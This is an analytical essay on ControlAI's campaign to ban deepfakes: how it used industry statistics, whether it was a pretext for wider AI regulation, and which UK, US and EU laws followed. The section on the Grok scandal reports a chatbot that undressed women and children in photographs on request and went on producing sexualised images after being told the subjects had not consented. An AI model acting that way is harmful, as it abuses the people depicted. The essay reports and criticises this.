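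Deepfakes also started from a low base. Biometric Update's *Onfido releases 2024 Identity Fraud Report and launches Fraud Lab* noted that less sophisticated fraud made up 80.3% of attacks. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Sumsub, another verification company, put deepfakes at 7% of identity fraud attempts in 2024, compared with 50% for forged documents. Sumsub had found a tenfold increase in deepfakes between 2022 and 2023, less than a third of the increase Onfido reported for the same period.

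ControlAI did not invent either of its figures, and deepfakes were spreading quickly. But ControlAI took the most dramatic numbers available from companies that benefit from public alarm, dropped the qualifications, and presented them as facts about society as a whole.

### What people had seen, and the elections

There was little independent evidence to use instead. Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) complain in *Behind the Deepfake* that knowledge of how far deepfakes have spread rests largely on industry reports. They surveyed 1,403 UK adults for the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI and data science, between 31 May and 5 June 2024, as ControlAI's campaign was ending.

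Of the respondents, 90.4% were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of deepfakes, but only 18.8% had come across deepfake pornography, and only 9% had encountered a deepfake that impersonated someone they knew for a scam. About half had seen deepfakes of entertainers, and about half had seen ones made for fun or education. When asked to pick from a list of remedies, 72.1% chose strict laws against creating and distributing harmful deepfakes, more than chose any other option.

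These answers depend on people remembering and recognising fakes, so Sippy and colleagues checked them by asking about six real political deepfakes and five that had never existed. On average, 9.1% of people remembered seeing each real deepfake and 3.5% remembered seeing each fictitious one. Subtracting the false memories left true exposure at 5.7% (the published figures are rounded).

Sexual deepfakes can be a serious problem despite low exposure, because a fake can do terrible damage to the woman in it even if only her classmates or colleagues see it. A national survey of 1,403 people will also find few victims. Low exposure weakens the argument about elections more, because a deepfake can hardly swing a national vote unless it reaches many voters and changes their minds.

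Miotti and Wasil had warned of a growing threat to democracy in a year when many large countries would vote. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at 2024 and concluded that generative AI had not had the large effects people predicted. They argue this is because voters are very hard to persuade by any means. In one experiment they cite, 1.7 million persuadable Americans saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months and were barely affected. Simon and Altay do not claim that deepfakes are harmless to the politicians in them, or that generative AI's effects will always be small.

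Political deepfakes still circulate. In an Opinium survey for the think tank Demos before the British local elections of May 2026, 30% of 2,005 adults said they had seen one (reported in Black, 2026, *Are deepfakes a threat to democracy?*). Sippy and colleagues' invented deepfakes are a reason to treat that figure with caution, and it does not show whether anyone voted differently.

### The advertising

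The campaign's website was much blunter than its policy paper. On the landing page, ControlAI warned that deepfakes "can steal your face, your voice, and your identity", and that anyone with internet access could make one from a single photo or ten seconds of speech. It asked visitors to write to their local representative. ControlAI also paid for the article in *Holyrood* magazine, but there is no readily available record of its other placements or its spending.

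Most of this copy is fair. Home Security Heroes found that a free tool could turn one clear photo into a minute of pornographic video in under 25 minutes, which supports the line about a single photo. The line on watermarks is exaggerated. ControlAI wrote that it was "simply impossible" to create ones that AI could not easily remove, but the Harvard researchers behind the claim had written about a determined adversary. The page also has almost nothing on how common these harms were, and visitors had to find the policy paper to read the argument.

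### The case for calling it a stepping stone

ControlAI wrote openly about having aims beyond a deepfake ban. The British poll that YouGov ran in October 2023 was mainly about other AI measures. It found 78% support for a global AI watchdog, 60% for an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, and 57% for slowing the growth of AI's abilities. The deepfake ban was the most popular measure, so ControlAI knew before it started the campaign that this was the easiest part of its programme to win support for.

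On the page reporting the deepfake polls, ControlAI moves within a few paragraphs from fake images to companies racing towards "godlike AI" that might kill everyone. It then argues that government regulation of the most advanced AI would "greatly reduce the existential risk posed by AI", and presents making deepfakes much harder to create as a side benefit. The page ends by inviting readers to help ban deepfakes.

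Miotti and Wasil are more restrained, but they also present the ban as a step toward wider AI regulation. They connect their proposal to "systemic regulation", the idea that governments should regulate AI as a technology and not just its individual uses. In their conclusion, they call deepfakes one of the first clear cases of AI progress threatening society, and describe a chance to act on them while "putting in place guardrails and processes" against later dangers. For examples of other policies they say will be needed, they cite two of their own papers, one on extinction and the other on a global cap on computing power.

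The design of the ban also suggests that it was a step toward wider AI regulation. Firms that rent out processors can see little of what their customers generate, so making them liable would probably do less against deepfakes than any other part of the proposal. But a government that wanted to cap the computing power behind advanced AI would first need those firms to know their customers and monitor what they do, so this duty would have been the most useful one for ControlAI's main cause. The other duties would have helped that cause less, since training a model to refuse requests for nude images, for example, does not make it any less capable.

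### Alfour and Habryka

The argument became public in early 2026, more than a year after the campaign had ended. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's current campaign on superintelligence, published an attack on AI policy groups that avoid talking about extinction. He wrote that ControlAI had begun with short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, "to get things going funding-wise", and had later raised the money for a long campaign on superintelligence. That campaign first used traditional methods, whose results he called unclear, before the group turned to briefing politicians directly about extinction.

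Oliver Habryka, who runs the Californian non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure and also worries about extinction, replied that the deepfake campaign had been misleading. He thought it had greatly exaggerated the importance of deepfakes, chosen its statistics to persuade, and relied on mood instead of argument. He also guessed that it was in bad faith and that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Leaving extinction aside, he said, regulating AI heavily because of deepfakes would obviously not be worth it, and he offered to make that case.

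Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He restated the slogans more plainly, saying that deepfakes make scams and identity theft easier, that most people find non-consensual pornography abhorrent, and that the fakes will be everywhere once the models are public. He said Habryka had judged the campaign by its home page when the arguments were in the report. He also asked which parts of the text had exaggerated the problem, and invited Habryka to set out the costs and benefits, which neither of them did in the exchange.

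Habryka was wrong that the campaign lacked arguments, since the policy paper has plenty. He was largely right about the statistics, and the 3,000% figure would have been a good answer to Alfour's question. The campaign did not need to exaggerate the problem of sexual deepfakes, but its fears about the 2024 elections look overdone in hindsight. The likely loss of many downloadable models would strongly support Habryka's side, but neither ControlAI nor its critics have tried to put a value on it.

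Another commenter was glad that ControlAI had stopped working on deepfakes, and said that campaigns on current issues often lead people into dishonest scaremongering. The critics in this exchange share at least some of ControlAI's fears about advanced AI. The free-speech group FIRE has attacked similar legislation, but it was writing about an American bill, not about ControlAI.

### Pretext, precedent or funding

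The campaign was a pretext if ControlAI's leaders cared little about deepfakes and used them to seek controls on AI that they could not get openly. They soon moved on to other issues, which suggests that it may have been. *2025 Poll Results* (2025), ControlAI's summary of a YouGov survey of 2,344 UK adults that January, promotes licensing, the monitoring of large computing clusters and limits on superintelligence, and does not mention deepfakes. But small organisations change subject for many reasons, and Habryka offered his view of the leaders' motives only as a guess.

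It would also be odd for ControlAI to disclose a pretext on the campaign's own website. The published record fits better with the view that ControlAI thought deepfakes were a real harm and also saw a law against them as a useful precedent. Campaigners often choose their first law with a second in mind, which is not dishonest as long as their allies know. But ControlAI could have been more open with the politicians it asked to sign its statement, which does not mention extinction, the group's main concern. Signatories could have discovered that concern in a minute or two, but they had no reason to look for it from reading the statement.

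Alfour holds that people in AI policy who believe in extinction risk should make that abundantly clear. The website meets that standard, but the politicians' statement does not. He seems to partly accept this, since he told one critic that the passage of his essay praising ControlAI's newer methods was mainly about not running more campaigns like the one on deepfakes.

His remark about funding is the only account of motive from inside the group, and it is ambiguous. Donors may have been willing to fund work on deepfakes but not on superintelligence, or ControlAI may have wanted a quick success to show to donors who already shared its fears. In either case, its concern about deepfakes could have been sincere or a pretext.

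ControlAI's grant applications from late 2023 would help settle the matter, because they would show what it told donors the campaign was for. Notes of its meetings with the politicians who signed would also help. The most telling evidence would be its response to an offer of half the programme, a tough law on creators and purpose-built tools that left cloud companies alone. ControlAI would have welcomed that law if it mainly wanted to protect women from fake pornography, but would have seen little point in it if it mainly wanted to slow AI.

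## How much of the proposal has become law, and did the campaign bring it about?

Lawmakers have enacted much of what ControlAI wanted done about sexual deepfakes, but very little of the rest of its proposal. Fake investment videos and deepfakes of politicians still fall mostly under older laws on fraud and elections. There is little sign that the campaign brought about the new laws, although several politicians who endorsed it worked on them.

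For sexual deepfakes of adults, the law at the start of December 2026 looks like this:

| | United Kingdom | United States (federal) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Offence to make or request one | No offence of making one | Left to member states |
| Distributors | Offence to share one | Offence to publish one | Left to member states |
| Platforms | Removal within 48 hours of a report | Removal within 48 hours of a request | General duties on illegal content |
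| Model developers | Offence to make a tool for the purpose | No specific duty | Ban on such systems, and duties for large models |
| Model providers | Offence to supply such a tool | No specific duty | Ban on offering such systems |
| Compute providers | No duty to monitor | No duty to monitor | No duty to monitor |

The British offences apply in England and Wales, while the duties on platforms cover the whole country.

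### Making and sharing in Britain

When the campaign began, sharing a sexual deepfake was already a crime, but making one was not. The sharing offence, part of the Online Safety Act 2023, took effect on 31 January 2024, by coincidence the day ControlAI published its policy statement. It carries up to six months in prison, or up to two years if the sharer wanted to cause distress or obtain sexual gratification.

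In April 2024 Rishi Sunak's government announced an offence to fill that gap. Someone who made a sexual deepfake of an adult in order to alarm, humiliate or distress the victim would face an unlimited fine, even if they never shared it. Ministers planned to add the offence to the Criminal Justice Bill, but Sunak called a general election in May and the bill fell when Parliament dissolved.

The idea returned in the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* records that the House of Lords agreed to an amendment on 5 February 2025, and Parliament passed the bill that June. Section 138 of the Act creates two offences: making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, and asking someone else to make one. Richard Nelson LLP's *Sharing images without consent* explains that the second offence applies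 whether the request is public or private, and whether or not the image is ever made. A person accused of it can offer a reasonable excuse as a defence.

This is a better law than the one Sunak's ministers proposed, because prosecutors don't have to prove a motive. It also largely avoids the problem of labelled fakes. The offence depends on what the image appears to show, so a caption admitting that AI made it should be no defence. But the maximum sentence, as Parliament passed it, is six months, compared with ten years in Lord Clement-Jones's amendment of February 2024.

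Ministers then waited about seven months to bring the section into force. Alex Davies-Jones, a justice minister, signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* on 15 January 2026, during the scandal over the chatbot Grok. Both offences took effect on 6 February.

Under the Crime and Policing Act, which Parliament passed in April 2026, platforms must also take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. The wording in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) is slightly weaker. It requires "proportionate systems and processes designed to take down" the images, so a platform that misses one image has not necessarily broken the law. In September, Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, warned companies that they had only weeks left to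 put in place measures to stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

### The tools

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is the closest any British law has come to covering the deepfake supply chain as ControlAI proposed. Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is three years, and directors who consent to the offence or connive in it are also guilty.

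Under the section, the offence depends on whether a reasonable person would consider that the maker supplied the tool for that use. The maker's private intentions, which worried Miotti and Wasil in an earlier bill, therefore matter much less. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as Miotti and Wasil seemed to want, and "all reasonable steps" sounds more demanding than ordinary reasonable care.

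The section is also narrower than the proposal in that it covers only intimate images and gives victims no new right to sue. It plainly covers an app that advertises the removal of clothes. It is much less clear whether it covers a general-purpose image model that some customers misuse, because a prosecutor would first have to show that the company supplied the model *for use as* an intimate image generator. The Home Office's guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only came out on 15 October, and it will probably take a contested prosecution to settle the point.

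The law treats companies that merely host a tool very differently from how ControlAI wanted. A host commits no offence if it did not know what a customer had stored and promptly removed the tool on finding out. It has no duty to search for such tools. A cloud company that monitored its customers closely might even be worse off, because it would be more likely to gain the knowledge that makes it liable.

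Section 72 of the same Act sets out a separate offence for tools that make child sexual abuse images. It punishes possession as well as making and supply, with up to five years in prison. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the target as models that someone has "optimised" for the purpose, often to produce the likeness of real children. In August 2026, the official text of the Act still marked this offence as not in force.

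The Act may still reach general-purpose AI by another route. Section 248 lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to give AI services duties over illegal AI-generated content and to extend the rules on fraudulent advertising to them. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they produce draft regulations first. If they use the power fully, they could impose duties on model providers similar to those ControlAI proposed, and Ofcom would enforce them with fines.

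### The United States and the European Union

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone, including AI fakes, without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The Act does not punish making a deepfake in private, and it requires nothing of the developer of the AI model used to make one.

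In *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes*, Cumming (2024) quoted two members of the House, Republican Jake LaTurner and Democrat Joe Morelle, who both said that developers should be liable for deepfakes. The headline is misleading because these were the views of two members, not a decision of the House. Congress passed the Take It Down Act the following year without making developers liable.

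Two other bills would let victims sue. The DEFIANCE Act would let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue for damages. The Senate passed one version in 2024, which died in the House of Representatives, and another in January 2026. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone control over digital copies of their voice and likeness. It stalled in Senate committees in 2025, and its sponsors revived it in 2026, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*. It had not become law by the middle of that year. OpenAI and IBM support it, which suggests they do not expect it to burden general-purpose models much.

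The European Union has gone further with developers by amending the AI Act to prohibit systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted the change on 29 June 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives as examples generating nude images of real people and editing the clothes out of existing photos. The prohibition began to apply on 2 December 2026. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

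Euronews reported in May that the provisional deal would make developers of large models directly responsible if people used their systems to make non-consensual nudes, and would require them to build in permanent safeguards. If regulators read the final text that way, it is closer to the duty ControlAI proposed for developers than anything in British or American law. That duty is also the hardest to apply to downloadable models, for the same reasons as ControlAI's version. The rule is only a few days old, and nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will apply it.

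### The Grok scandal

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late 2025 people found that it would undress women and children in photographs if asked, and the results flooded X, as Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* recounts. It should have been an easy case for ControlAI's proposed law, because companies under the same control had trained the model, offered it to the public and run the network on which the pictures spread. Grok's own account also posted many of the pictures, so victims could easily have proved which model made them.

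British law covered only part of the case. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later, but it was investigating X as a social network, not xAI as the developer. Ofcom (2026) explained in an update on 3 February that the Online Safety Act covers search engines, publishers of pornography and services where users share content with each other. If a chatbot makes an image in a private conversation without searching the web, the Act generally does not apply unless the image is pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone version of Grok for creating illegal images.

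Other authorities did look at xAI itself. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened an investigation into both companies on 3 February. It covers how xAI developed and ran Grok, including whether there were proper safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January. On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation under the EU's law on online platforms.

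X said it had introduced measures to deal with the problem, but they were not enough. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes explicit material still on the Grok platform in June. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented.

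According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom used test accounts to run a behavioural audit of X and Grok in February and March. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports one concrete change: X now consistently blocks age-restricted pornography for unverified accounts. Ofcom notes that the earlier failure to do so was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The main case was still open after nine months, with no provisional finding. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

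An advantage of ControlAI's proposal is that it would have allowed the women in the pictures to sue xAI for failing to train Grok to refuse, without waiting for a regulator. The scandal is the best evidence that the group was right to look beyond creators and platforms. The new offence in section 99 came into force too late for the January images, but it might apply to a similar case. The section covers conduct abroad only by British nationals and British organisations, so prosecutors would have to argue that an American company had supplied its tool in England.

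### Who brought the laws about

ControlAI doesn't claim to have changed the law, and its list of achievements stops at draft bills. Its press page includes the government's April 2024 announcement and a March 2024 *Guardian* headline about Labour considering a ban on "nudification". Both appeared during the campaign, but timing alone is weak evidence of influence. The announcement quoted Cally Jane Beech, a former *Love Island* contestant and victim of deepfakes, and the editor of *Glamour*, a magazine that had campaigned on the subject.

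Clement-Jones's two amendments from February 2024 are the closest thing in Parliament to the draft amendment that ControlAI offered MPs. They may have come from that draft, although ControlAI does not list them as an achievement. They went no further because the bill they were meant for also fell at the election.

Work on the laws against sharing and making intimate deepfakes began before the campaign. In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reform in England and Wales, recommended offences for sharing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes. It advised against criminalising making a deepfake without sharing it. Campaigners for victims, such as the End Violence Against Women Coalition and the legal scholar Clare McGlynn, argued that making one was itself abusive. Baroness Owen took up their case in the Lords, first with her own bill in September 2024 and then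 with amendments to the data bill.

Owen had also signed ControlAI's statement, so she is the most obvious link between the campaign and a law. But her bill covered people who make or request the images and left out the supply chain, which was the distinctive part of ControlAI's proposal. If ControlAI had been her main influence, she would probably have included some duty on developers. The campaign may still have helped to interest her in the subject, since she signed the statement months before she introduced her bill.

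The ban on nudification tools is closer to ControlAI's proposal. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) attribute the ban to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and to an amendment by Baroness Bertin. Bertin had led a review of pornography for the government and is not among ControlAI's listed supporters. The strategy dates from December 2025, so the government promised the ban before the worst of the Grok scandal.

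Two other connections are less direct. In July 2024 Jess Phillips, another signatory, became the Home Office minister responsible for tackling violence against women. Baroness Kidron, who also signed, pressed the government to outlaw AI models for making child abuse images. But both had worked on these subjects for years, which is probably why they signed. They would have done much the same work if ControlAI had never approached them.

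Lawmakers elsewhere credited other people. The American senators behind the Take It Down Act named two teenage victims, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani. Mani was one of the New Jersey schoolgirls in Miotti and Wasil's paper. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the negotiations, said the Parliament had "fought for the ban". The Grok scandal surely helped too. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, the British government said it would make creating and requesting such images priority offences under the Online Safety Act, which obliges platforms to take steps to prevent them.

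In early 2026, Gabriel Alfour said it was "hard to know how instrumental we were." He was talking about the traditional methods that ControlAI used in its work on superintelligence after the deepfake campaign, until it began briefing politicians directly in March 2025. The deepfake campaign had relied on much the same methods, so his doubt applies to it as well.
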